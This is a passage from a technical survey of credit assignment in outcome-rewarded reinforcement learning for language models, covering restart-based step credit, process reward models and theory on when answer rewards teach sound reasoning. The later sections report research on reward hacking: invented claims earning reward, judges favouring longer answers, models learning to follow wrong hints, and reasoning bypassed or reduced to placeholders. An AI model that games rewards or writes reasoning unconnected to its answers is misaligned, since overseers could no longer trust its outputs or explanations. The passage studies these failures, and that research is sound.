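and a 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.83. Sixteen restarts therefore can't rule out that the step made no difference. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 170 restarts at each point.

Each stopping point is both the end of one step and the start of the next, so a 20-step solution has 20 points to restart from. With eight restarts at each point, the model writes 160 continuations that average about half the length of the solution, or as much text as 84 complete solutions. By the same calculation, assigning credit within a single 100-step attempt of 23,000 tokens takes about 9 million tokens with eight restarts per point and nearly 200 million with 170.

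Training can work with far fewer, because errors in individual credits average out over many steps and problems. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) restarted the model from the beginning and end of each reasoning step and used the change in success rate as the advantage of every token in that step. In one example, a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem about complex numbers. Announcing that it will expand a product leaves the chance at 40%, carrying out the expansion raises it to 100%, and the last three steps leave it there. The five steps therefore get credits of 0, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. These add up to the final reward minus the initial chance of success, which is the whole attempt's advantage before any rescaling. Uniform credit would give 0.6 to all five steps. This pattern seems typical, since most steps in a sample of solutions to MATH problems changed the chance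 of success little or not at all.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on test problems, with nine restarts per point for VinePPO. GRPO gives every part of a response the same credit, while PPO assigns credit using a learned value network.

| Training | RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.3 | 15.5 | 69.6 | 32.8 |
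| GRPO | 44.6 | 17.8 | 74.8 | 36.4 |
| PPO | 50.1 | 18.1 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
| VinePPO | 53.4 | 23.0 | 80.1 | 46.0 |

All the methods trained on the same number of complete attempts, but VinePPO also had to generate the restarts, so each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the larger one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds for the larger one. With one restart per point, the small model scored 19.9% on MATH, compared with 18.1% under PPO, and with three it scored 21.2%. These are small models from 2024 writing short solutions. I would expect the trade-off between slower rounds and faster learning to favour VinePPO less at 23,000 tokens, where each restart requires generating much more text.

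### Cheaper substitutes for restarts

PPO's value network predicts the reward, and a step's credit is the change in that prediction. This requires no extra text, though the network for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 112 GB of memory during training. The method depends on the network distinguishing promising partial solutions from hopeless ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this by running 256 restarts from each point, which gave a close estimate of the true success rate. They then compared the network's ratings of five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the network rated the best step highest barely more often than chance.

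The same network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards, so it looked well trained by a standard measure. The two findings can both hold if most of that variance is between easy and hard problems. A network can learn which problems the model usually solves without learning which of two continuations is better, and only the second helps divide credit within an attempt. Value functions are still useful where restarts are slow. Resetting a software environment can take minutes, and Zhang reports that AgentPRM, which learns values for an agent's turns, needed about an eighth as many samples as restart-based labelling.

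Another shortcut uses a worked solution from the training data as a reference. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning into segments and credits each one by how much it raises the model's probability of the known answer and of the reference solution. The model only has to score existing text, which is much faster than writing new text. The method assumes that successful solutions very unlike the reference are rare. The authors concede that the estimates could be nonsensical where such solutions are common. They consider the assumption safe for mathematics because answers there are usually unique, but a problem with one answer can have several quite different proofs.

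*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much altering each token changes the model's final answer, then shifts the advantage towards the influential tokens while keeping its total the same. A faster version estimates the influence of all the tokens in one backward pass and does about as well. Both versions beat GRPO on mathematics tests. However, an influential token does not always deserve credit, because it can make the answer worse. If the attempt succeeds anyway, the extra weight would reinforce that token.

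A trainer can also save money by updating on fewer steps. Zhang's CARL updates an agent only at decisions where the model was especially uncertain. CARL matched the full version with 72% fewer gradient updates, which fits the finding that most steps make little difference.

### When no restart succeeds

Restarts give no information about a problem that the model never solves. Yang and colleagues collected a set of Olympiad-level problems on which more than 80% of the groups of attempts contained no success at the start of training. In their method, the model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step alone. Checking work against a solution is easier than finding the solution, so the model that made the attempt can also correct it.

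They tested the replacements on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 128 times each. The model succeeded 0.07% of the time when it continued from the original wrong step, and equally often when it drew a new step from just before the error. It succeeded 1.56% of the time when it continued from the replacement. The number of problems it solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 29 to 80.

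When the model proposed a replacement without seeing the reference solution, the success rate was only 0.17%, so most of the gain came from information in the reference rather than the model's ability to spot its own mistakes. The researchers discarded replacements that stated the final answer, but a replacement can still supply the key idea.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the text before the error followed by the replacement, leaving out the successful continuation. Including the continuation reduced the number of problems solved from 202 to 111 out of 235. They argue that copying complete solutions makes the model's output less varied, so it explores less in the reinforcement learning that follows. After reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy was nearly 14% higher than the original model's on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of International Mathematical Olympiad-style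 questions. That gain includes any contribution from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the training pool drew on other problems from the same benchmark. They also report better results than from reinforcement learning alone. The method's main drawback is that someone has to supply a worked solution to every problem.

### Step scorers trained on final answers

A step scorer, usually called a process reward model, estimates whether a partial solution is still correct. Human labels for each step are expensive, so several groups have trained scorers using only final answers. One common approach, Math-Shepherd, generates many completions from each step and labels the step good if enough of them reach the correct final answer.

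Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid restarts. They assume that a solution is correct exactly when it contains no wrong step. Their scorer gives each partial solution a probability of error $p_t$ and combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training compares the combined value $\hat p$ with whether the final answer was wrong. The weights favour the points with the highest error probabilities, more strongly when α is smaller. If the three error probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, $\hat p$ is 0.52 at α = 1 and 0.87 at α = 0.2. Using only the largest probability would match the assumption more directly, but when Jia and colleagues tried it, the scorer learned to judge the complete solution and gave meaningless scores to everything earlier. The complete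 solution contains all the evidence about the answer, so the scorer didn't have to find the step where the error came in.

They tested the scorers on ProcessBench, where a scorer must locate the first error in a solution or recognize that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, with a maximum of 100. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base, their scorer averaged 40.2, against 38.1 for the next best method and 27.8 for Math-Shepherd, so even the best of these scorers is far from reliably finding errors. On the hardest of the four subsets, their scorer reached only 19.9, while another method scored 25.1. They chose α by its score on one of the other subsets, so the average slightly overstates the method's performance.

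The weakest-link assumption can fail in two ways. A flawed solution may reach the right answer by luck, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may make an error and then correct it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for corrections by estimating two probabilities at each step: $b_t$, that the step breaks valid reasoning, and $r_t$, that it repairs faulty reasoning. The probability $v_t$ that the reasoning is currently valid is then

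$$v_t=v_{t-1}(1-b_t)+(1-v_{t-1})\,r_t$$

The final answer trains the last value, and the error signal passes back through the chain to every earlier step. The resulting scorer did 5.6% better on average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an existing 7-billion-parameter scorer, at guiding a search through partial solutions, and 2.1% better as a source of reward in reinforcement learning. It also learned from a fifth of a large set of human step labels, and its outcome data had been filtered to remove correct answers with invalid reasoning, so final answers alone were apparently too noisy a signal.

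### Removing parts of a finished text

For a note or a summary, a natural alternative is to delete a sentence from the finished text and see how much worse the reader does. This leave-one-out share measures only the sentence's effect on the reader, because the rest of the text stays the same. A restart also captures how the sentence changed what the writer wrote next.

Leave-one-out misjudges credit when sentences overlap or depend on each other. Suppose two sentences in the lender's note both reveal the same lawsuit. The reader is right 90% of the time with either or both, and 50% of the time with neither. Deleting either one changes nothing, so each gets zero credit even though together they are worth 0.4. If instead the reader needs both sentences to understand the lawsuit, deleting either one lowers accuracy by 0.4, and the credits add up to 0.8.

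The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each sentence a share of the credit so that the shares always add up to the total effect. It adds the sentences one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each contributes when added. In the overlapping case, a sentence contributes 0.4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is 0.2. In the case where the reader needs both sentences, it contributes 0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is again 0.2.

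Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every combination of sentences, and a note with 20 sentences has 2²⁰, or just over a million. Zhang describes SCAR, which estimates Shapley values for segments of reasoning from a sample of the combinations, and SHARP, which does the same for groups of agents. SHARP reported average improvements of 23.7% over single-agent baselines and 14.1% over multi-agent ones. Both kinds of share also assume that a text with sentences removed is still a fair test. That's reasonable for a list of facts about a company, but more doubtful for a proof, where deleting the definition of a variable makes every later line that uses it unintelligible.

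### Two models, one reward

When the writer and the reader are separate models, they usually receive the same final reward, and one can take the blame for the other's mistake. In the earlier example with three notes, note A led to a correct prediction 90% of the time, against an average of 65%. In one run out of ten the reader gets it wrong anyway. The run's advantage is then −0.65, and if the writer receives that number, its best note becomes less likely. We can split the advantage at the point where the note ends:

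$$R-V(x)=\big[V(x,z)-V(x)\big]+\big[R-V(x,z)\big]$$

V(x) is the average reward for this company, and V(x, z) is the average reward after note z. The writer's credit is V(x, z) − V(x), or 0.90 − 0.65 = +0.25. The reader's credit is the final reward minus V(x, z), or 0 − 0.90 = −0.90. To estimate V(x, z), a program runs the reader several times on the same note, which takes little compute if predictions are short.

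These credits are valid only while the other model stays roughly the same. Suppose the writer marks risky companies with the word "strained", while the reader treats only "tight" as a warning. Predictions are right 90% of the time when the two agree on a word and 10% when they don't. Either model could raise accuracy from 10% to 90% by switching to the other's word while the other stayed fixed. If both switch in the same update, they still disagree. Real updates shift probabilities gradually, so a complete swap is unlikely, but old estimates of a note's value still go out of date as the reader learns. A team can avoid the problem by training the models in turns or, as in *s3*, by freezing the one that answers.

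Sharing a baseline between models can also cause problems. Suppose a search model's runs earn an average reward of 0.2 and a coding model's runs earn 0.8. A common baseline of 0.5 would discourage most of what the search model does and encourage most of what the coding model does, regardless of how good each action is. Zhang describes Dr. MAS, which gives each agent its own baseline and scale. Dr. MAS reported a 5.6% improvement on mathematics tasks, and its training remained stable where the standard multi-agent version of GRPO diverged.

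In *PARM*, Fan, Shao and colleagues (2026) used the final result to judge the upstream text without changing either of the models that write. In their main system, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model turns a word problem, such as one about scheduling, into a mathematical formulation, and another writes a program to solve it. Each model produces 32 candidates, and a scorer at each stage picks one. The researchers trained the first scorer to prefer formulations that had led to at least one verified solution over those that had led to none.

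On NL4Opt, a set of 100 such problems, the system solved 39% without scorers, 47% with only the formulation scorer, 48% with only the program scorer and 50% with both. Choosing among the candidates at random also gave 39%, so the improvement came from the scorers' choices. On GSM8K, where the first stage writes a plan, the plan scorer alone raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.5%, the program scorer alone raised it to 93.1%, and both together raised it to 96.3%. Most of the room for improvement on GSM8K was therefore in the planning stage.

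It is less clear that training on the pipeline's own results mattered. The table compares the percentage of problems solved using off-the-shelf scorers with the percentage solved using the same scorers after that training.

| Problem set (number of problems) | Skywork scorers, before → after | Qwen and Skywork scorers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt (100) | 44 → 50 | 49 → 49 |
| IndustryOR (100) | 11 → 13 | 13 → 16 |
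| NLP4LP (65) | 11 → 12 | 8 → 13 |
| ComplexOR (19) | 16 → 11 | 5 → 11 |

Most of these differences are only a few problems, and one is in the wrong direction. The labels may be part of the reason. In the GSM8K test, each plan had ten programs. A plan whose programs work only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success, which would give it the same label as a plan whose programs almost always work. Averaging the ten results would have come closer to the plan's actual credit.

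### Credit and correctness

A trainer can measure a step's contribution to the reward more precisely by running more restarts. Jia and colleagues object to restart-based labels because this contribution can fail to match the step's correctness. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem and then writes a false equation, but nearly always corrects it. The chance stays at 60%, so the false equation gets a credit of zero. If the model instead begins a valid proof that it usually fails to finish, the chance might fall to 30%. The valid step then gets a credit of −0.3, and training discourages it.

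A false statement can also earn positive credit. Suppose a company is about to default because its largest customer has left, but the lender's writer misses this and invents a lawsuit. If the false claim raises the reader's forecast of default from 0.4 to 0.8, the log score rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. More restarts would only confirm this increase.

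## When does rewarding the answer teach correct steps?

The invented lawsuit was rewarded because that company really was about to default. If the writer also invents lawsuits for healthy companies, raising the forecast from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the reward by ln 3, or about 1.10, each time a company survives. Each default raises the reward by only 0.69, so inventing lawsuits raises the average reward only if more than about 61% of the companies they are invented for default. Rewarding the answer can therefore teach a writer to stop making things up, provided that false steps lead to worse answers often enough.

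### The task-advantage ratio

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out this condition for a simplified model that already has the skills it needs but must learn to combine them. At each step the model chooses one skill from a fixed list, such as adding one column of a long sum, and the skill determines the next token. A checker then accepts or rejects the result. Training changes only how often the model chooses each skill at each step. The task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step is

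$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{skill chosen})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{skill not chosen})}$$

If the model succeeds 30% of the time when it chooses the skill and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio is 1.5. On average, training strengthens a skill whose ratio is above 1 and weakens one whose ratio is below 1. It strengthens a wrong step with a ratio of 1.5 as much as a correct step with the same ratio, if the model chooses both equally often.

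The expected change in the chosen token's logit is a constant multiplied by

$$P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{success})\,\big(1-P(\text{chosen})\big)\,\Big(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\Big)$$

Suppose the model chooses the skill in 40% of attempts. Its overall success rate is then 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.24, and half of the successful attempts contain the skill. The product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.10, which equals the skill's share of successful attempts minus its share of all attempts, 0.50 − 0.40. Algebra shows that the two are always equal. The three-note example gave the same kind of difference when the writer learned from its successes.

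The main theorem gives conditions under which this process finds the correct sequence of skills. It assumes that the skills themselves never change, that no two skills propose the same token, and that the correct sequence always passes the check. For each problem, the model makes new attempts until one passes, and training uses only the passing attempts, with no KL penalty. The most demanding assumption is that the correct skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α above zero, while every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. This must hold for every model that chooses each correct skill at least as often as the starting model does.

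Under these conditions, the number of updates needed to reach a success rate of 1 − ε is at most proportional to

$$\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)\frac{S^2\log(S/m)}{m^2},\qquad m=\min(\varepsilon,p_0)$$

Here S is the number of steps and p₀ is the lowest starting probability of the correct skill at any step. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the bound. If the target is 90% success and one necessary skill starts at 1% instead of 10%, the bound grows more than a hundredfold.

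The margin α depends on how well the model recovers from errors. In one version of the problem, each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by λ, the chance of recovering from that step. The correct skill's ratio is then 1/λ. If the model recovers from half of its errors, the ratio is 2. If it recovers from 99% of them, the ratio is 1.01, and the factor 1 + 1/α rises from 2 to 100. Training therefore removes errors slowly when the model nearly always corrects them.

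The bound is also on the number of updates, not attempts. Suppose the model chooses the correct skill half the time at each step and recovers from half of its errors. Each step then multiplies the chance of success by 0.75. A 20-step problem takes about 315 attempts for each success, and a 100-step problem takes about 3 trillion. So if all the problems are long, training can require few updates and still be impossible in practice.

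### When correct steps have no advantage

Barzilai and colleagues give two examples in which the method struggles or fails. In the first, a parity problem, the input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a secret subset of them. For each bit in turn, the model either multiplies it into a running product or skips it. Any wrong subset gives the right answer for exactly half of all strings. A correct choice at one bit therefore helps only when every other choice is correct too.

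If the model starts by choosing at random, the ratio for a correct choice is 1 + 1/2^(d−1) for a string of d bits. At 20 bits the ratio is about 1.000002, and it would take roughly a trillion attempts for the typical sampling error to shrink to the ratio's difference from 1. According to the paper, such cases are unlikely in ordinary reasoning, where a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a correct answer.

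The second example needs only two steps. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the model has two skills, "write 1" and "write 2". Writing 1 twice always passes the check, writing 2 twice passes only if the prompt was 1, and mixed sequences always fail. Suppose the model starts out writing 1 a quarter of the time at each step. If it writes 1 first, it passes 25% of the time, because it needs another 1. If it writes 2 first, it needs another 2 and a prompt of 1, which happens 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of the time. Training therefore moves it towards writing 2, and it ends up passing half the time.

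If the model had started out writing 1 in 40% of its choices, the figures would be 40% and 30%, and training would lead to a perfect score. The starting rate has to be above one third for this to happen. A weak model is rarely rewarded for the correct first step because it usually gets the second step wrong. Training goes wrong in this example even though the checker reads both tokens, which makes it stricter than a check of the final answer.

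### Why the model needs easy problems

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a more positive result for a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The input is a scrambled list of arrows that link points into two separate chains, followed by a starting point. The model must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write other points first, and the run stops when it names either end, so guessing between the two ends is right half the time.

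Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem at every size in a single step. A one-layer transformer can solve it by writing out the chain point by point. But the reward doesn't require this direct route. Ran-Milo and colleagues also construct a model that earns almost the full reward even though it takes mostly backward steps along the correct chain, for as long as one likes, before it reaches the right end.

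They prove that training nevertheless finds the direct route if enough of the problems start near the end of a chain. The proof assumes a simplified one-layer network that is initially slightly more likely to step forwards than backwards. Training adjusts only its attention weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier token. Training time grows with the square of the chain length. The trained model can then follow chains from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any in the training problems.

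The easy problems matter because the reward hardly changes on long ones when the model's steps improve. Once the model makes a long jump, landing at least two places nearer to or farther from an end, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. As a simplified example, suppose a model makes such a jump 20% of the time at each step and otherwise moves forward. From two steps away, it reaches the end without a jump 64% of the time and guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases, for a success rate of 82%. From 30 steps away, its success rate is 50.06%. Reducing the chance of a jump to 19% raises the success rate by 0.8 percentage points from two steps away, but by only about 0.03 points from 30 steps away.

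If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. The proof of this result uses the exact average gradient, so drawing more samples would not help.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained two language models on systems of arithmetic equations, graded by how much reasoning they need. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other had already learned from worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind. The table shows accuracy at the hardest level.

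| Problems used in reinforcement learning | Ordinary model, tested at level 15 | Specially pre-trained model, tested at level 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test level | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| Every level up to the test level | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Only lower levels (up to 10 or 17) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Including easy problems helped even when the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems stayed the same, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Training on only very easy problems also failed. On a simpler version of the task, the researchers used a language model to classify 100 correct solutions by the trained model, and it classified 98 as tracing the chain of dependencies back from the target and then calculating forwards. This is good evidence of sound steps, although the sample excluded wrong answers and the task has an unusually clear best method.

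### Does scoring each step make learning easier?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from scored steps, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Coverage means, roughly, that the data contain the situations and choices a good model would need, often enough to learn from. This proof appears to conflict with the earlier results, which might suggest that answers are a much poorer source of training data than scored steps.

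"Statistically" here refers to how many examples the best possible learner would need, whereas Barzilai and Ran-Milo study one particular learner, the policy gradient. The parity problem shows the difference. With 20 bits there are about a million possible subsets, and each example with a known answer rules out half of the wrong ones. After 30 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets remaining is about 0.001. The answers contain all the information needed to find the right subset, but a model that changes its step choices by trial and error can hardly extract it.

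Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of training probably comes from the algorithms. Their theorem still allows for a large gap, though, since a factor of S² is 10,000 for a 100-step problem. They also show that where a trainer can check answers or run the model onwards from a partial solution, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. This supports using restarts to score steps, as VinePPO does.

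### Lucky guesses

How often worthless reasoning earns a reward depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts contain sound reasoning, which leads to the correct answer 90% of the time, and the rest end in a random guess. The next table shows which attempts would earn a reward for the answer.

| Possible answers | Guesses rewarded | Task-advantage ratio of sound reasoning | Sound attempts among those rewarded |
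|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 4 | 25% | 3.6 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 99.6% |

The last row is like AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Models rarely guess uniformly, so they guess correctly more often than the table shows, but a yes-or-no answer is still far easier to guess than a long numerical one.

Training favours sound reasoning even when a question has only two possible answers. If the model is repeatedly retrained on its correct attempts, the odds of a sound attempt multiply by 1.8 each round, and after eight rounds 96% of attempts are sound. A shortcut that beats chance is a bigger danger. If a weak model's careful reasoning is right 60% of the time and a crude rule of thumb is right 65% of the time, training will favour the rule of thumb, whatever reasons the model writes around it.

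Judge models are especially prone to this problem. A judge model compares two answers, writes a critique, and then names the better one. Developers often train it by rewarding verdicts that match human choices. Even if the critique describes an imaginary error, the verdict has about an even chance of being right. The trainer can show each pair in both orders and reward the judge only if it gets both right, which cuts the success rate of independent random guesses to 25%. But this check doesn't discourage a judge from always preferring the longer answer, because that judge gives the same verdict in either order.

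*Outcome Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the reasons given by judge models with those given by people. Training on verdicts alone made the two agree less. Adding this agreement to the reward reversed the decline and improved verdicts by about 5% on average across two benchmarks. However, agreement with human reasons is only an indirect measure of whether the judge's reasons are correct.

### Does reasoning improve along with the answers?

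For mathematics, the dispute began with a measure called pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the correct answer. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that RLVR often improved pass@K only when K was small. When K was large, the original models frequently did better than the trained ones. One interpretation was that training had made the model more consistent without teaching it any new reasoning.

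Wen and colleagues replied later that year in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They objected that pass@K counts a correct answer even when the reasoning before it is wrong. With enough attempts this matters even on AIME, where someone who guessed a number at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer at least once. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.)

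They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training with DAPO, and had a smaller reasoning model check each solution several times. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the original model's advantage at large K disappeared under the new measure, and the trained model stayed ahead. They also proved that if correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does, GRPO on average favours correct reasoning. This is the task-advantage condition applied to a whole chain of reasoning instead of one step.

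The condition is plausible for AIME problems, but the experiment's result depends on how reliable the checker is. A checker that sometimes accepts bad reasoning would probably help the original model at large K, because that model gets more correct answers by luck. But a trained model might write more polished errors, which are harder to spot.

Other work found a great deal of faulty reasoning behind correct answers. In 2025, Sheng and colleagues tested 29 language models on IneqMath, a set of inequality problems with short, checkable answers. Some problems ask for the best constant in an inequality, and others for the relation between two expressions. A model can often find the constant by trying a special case, such as setting all the variables equal, without proving that it works in general. The researchers used one automatic judge to check the answer and four to check the steps for common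 faults, including reliance on a special case.

When a solution had to pass all five judges, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points compared with checking only the answer. OpenAI's o1 scored below 10%. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much stronger, but the gap shows that a correct short answer can be weak evidence of a correct proof. The gap also fits the guessing argument, since working out a special case is a very good way to guess the answer.

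The two findings are compatible because Wen and colleagues asked whether training increases the amount of correct reasoning, while Sheng and colleagues asked how much of a finished model's reasoning is correct. In the two-answer row of the table above, one round of learning from successes raises the share of sound attempts from 20% to 31%, but most attempts are still unsound. Researchers at DeepMind reported in 2022 that feedback on steps reduced reasoning errors in solutions with correct answers, which also suggests that feedback on answers had left some of those errors in place.

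Some of the intermediate text may also contribute little to a higher score. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) split the work in each run between versions of a search agent from before and after reinforcement learning. The four jobs were reasoning, deciding when to search, writing queries and extracting the final answer. Testing all 16 ways of assigning them gave a Shapley value for each job, which measures how much its improvement contributed to the gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already wrote well-formatted answers, extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain and reasoning for less. For search agents, then, even a large gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the queries have improved.

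### Measuring what training makes more common

The task-advantage ratio applies to one choice at one step. People who worry about trained models often want to know about broader traits, such as a tendency to flatter users or invent evidence. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The aim is to let developers change the pressure behind an unwanted trait rather than only suppress the behaviour afterwards. Apollo Research reports that experiments on several training pipelines and models supported the framework.

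A separate paper from Cambridge shows how one measurement of this kind works. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Let s be a score for the trait in each output, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait score is then

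$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The first term is positive when training makes outputs with more of the trait more probable. The second term measures how the score of the same output changes, which can happen when s measures a model's internal activity. The second term is zero for a trait visible in the text, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. For example, a note containing an invented lawsuit scores the same before and after training.

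Suppose notes A and B in the three-note example both invent a lawsuit, while note C doesn't. One training step raised the share of notes with an invented lawsuit from 0.80 to 0.83, a covariance of +0.03. This happened even though the reward wasn't based on lawsuits and note B became less common. If an update refits the model exactly to its successes, the covariance for a single skill is the share of successful attempts that use the skill minus the share of all attempts that use it. This is the same 0.50 − 0.40 as in the theorem of Barzilai and colleagues.

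Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." In different runs the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates, the researchers gave each model 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The changes predicted by the covariance closely matched those measured from fresh answers.

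Correct arithmetic would have earned a higher reward than following hints in all of these runs. But if a small model gets, say, 40% of the questions right on its own, following a hint that is right 50% of the time earns more reward for now, just as writing 2 did for the weak model in the two-step example. The models had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment shows a bad habit becoming more common in answers rather than in written reasoning. The same calculation works for written reasoning if a researcher can score the trait reliably there, but researchers can't use it to anticipate a trait that nobody has thought to score.

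## Does the final answer come to depend on the text?

The models that Soubki and colleagues trained on hints answered with a single letter, so they wrote no reasoning that could have hidden the habit. Most reasoning models write at length before answering, but they can still ignore that text and predict the answer directly from the question.

### Why a bypassed text gets no training signal

Suppose the lender's reader receives the annual report x along with the note z. The average reward after a given note is

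$$r(x,z)=\sum_y p(y\mid x,z)\,R(y)$$

If the reader ignores the note, p(y | x, z) equals p(y | x) for every note, so every note has the same average reward. Call that reward c. The writer's term in the policy gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]=c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]=0$$

A careful note, an invented one and a blank page all earn the same reward, c. The average of ∇log π(z | x) is zero, as in the argument for subtracting a baseline, so rewarding the outcome does not, on average, train the model to write one note rather than another.

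The text can still change through sampling noise, the KL penalty or weights shared with the reader.

A partial bypass weakens the signal without removing it. If the reader follows the note 10% of the time and otherwise predicts from the report, the differences in reward between notes shrink to a tenth of their size. In the three-note example, the gradient for note A would fall from +0.125 to +0.0125, and detecting it would take roughly a hundred times as many samples. This can become self-reinforcing, because a reader that gets poor notes learns to ignore them, and the writer then gets almost no signal for improving them.

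The reader may also gain little from even a good note. The writer saw only the annual report, so its note can't contain information about the outcome that the report lacks. (A search query is different, because it brings in new documents.) The note helps only if it provides something the reader can't work out in one go, such as the sum of debts scattered over 200 pages. That is probably why the frozen reader of Wu and colleagues predicted better from a short profile than from a user's full history. Withholding x from the reader would prevent it from bypassing the note, but most systems don't do this.

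### Measuring whether a model uses its reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, defined two scores for a piece of reasoning. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. If the full reasoning has T tokens, the score is

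$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. With natural logarithms, a cut that lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 adds about 0.01 to the sum, and one that lowers it to 0.3 adds about 0.21. A score near zero means the model would have given much the same answer without most of its reasoning.

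The sufficiency score measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers delete any exact statement of the answer and have GPT-4o-mini follow what remains to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing and the matching answers don't have to be correct.

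They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. The 40 tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, and included rotating a matrix, counting letters and solving small sudokus. The reward depended on the answer.

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks. The reasoning sometimes became empty. On Futoshiki, a logic puzzle, the trained Llama model wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

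Tasks with low scores before training also tended to have low scores afterward. The rank correlation between a task's scores before and after training was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This fits the self-reinforcing bypass, but it could also be because tasks differ in how much reasoning they need.

The researchers then trained separate models to answer with no reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models finished about 5 percentage points ahead of the reasoning models on average. On tasks where either score ended high, the reasoning models were 18 points ahead. This comparison is stronger evidence of a bypass than the scores are, because it doesn't involve interrupting a model halfway through its reasoning.

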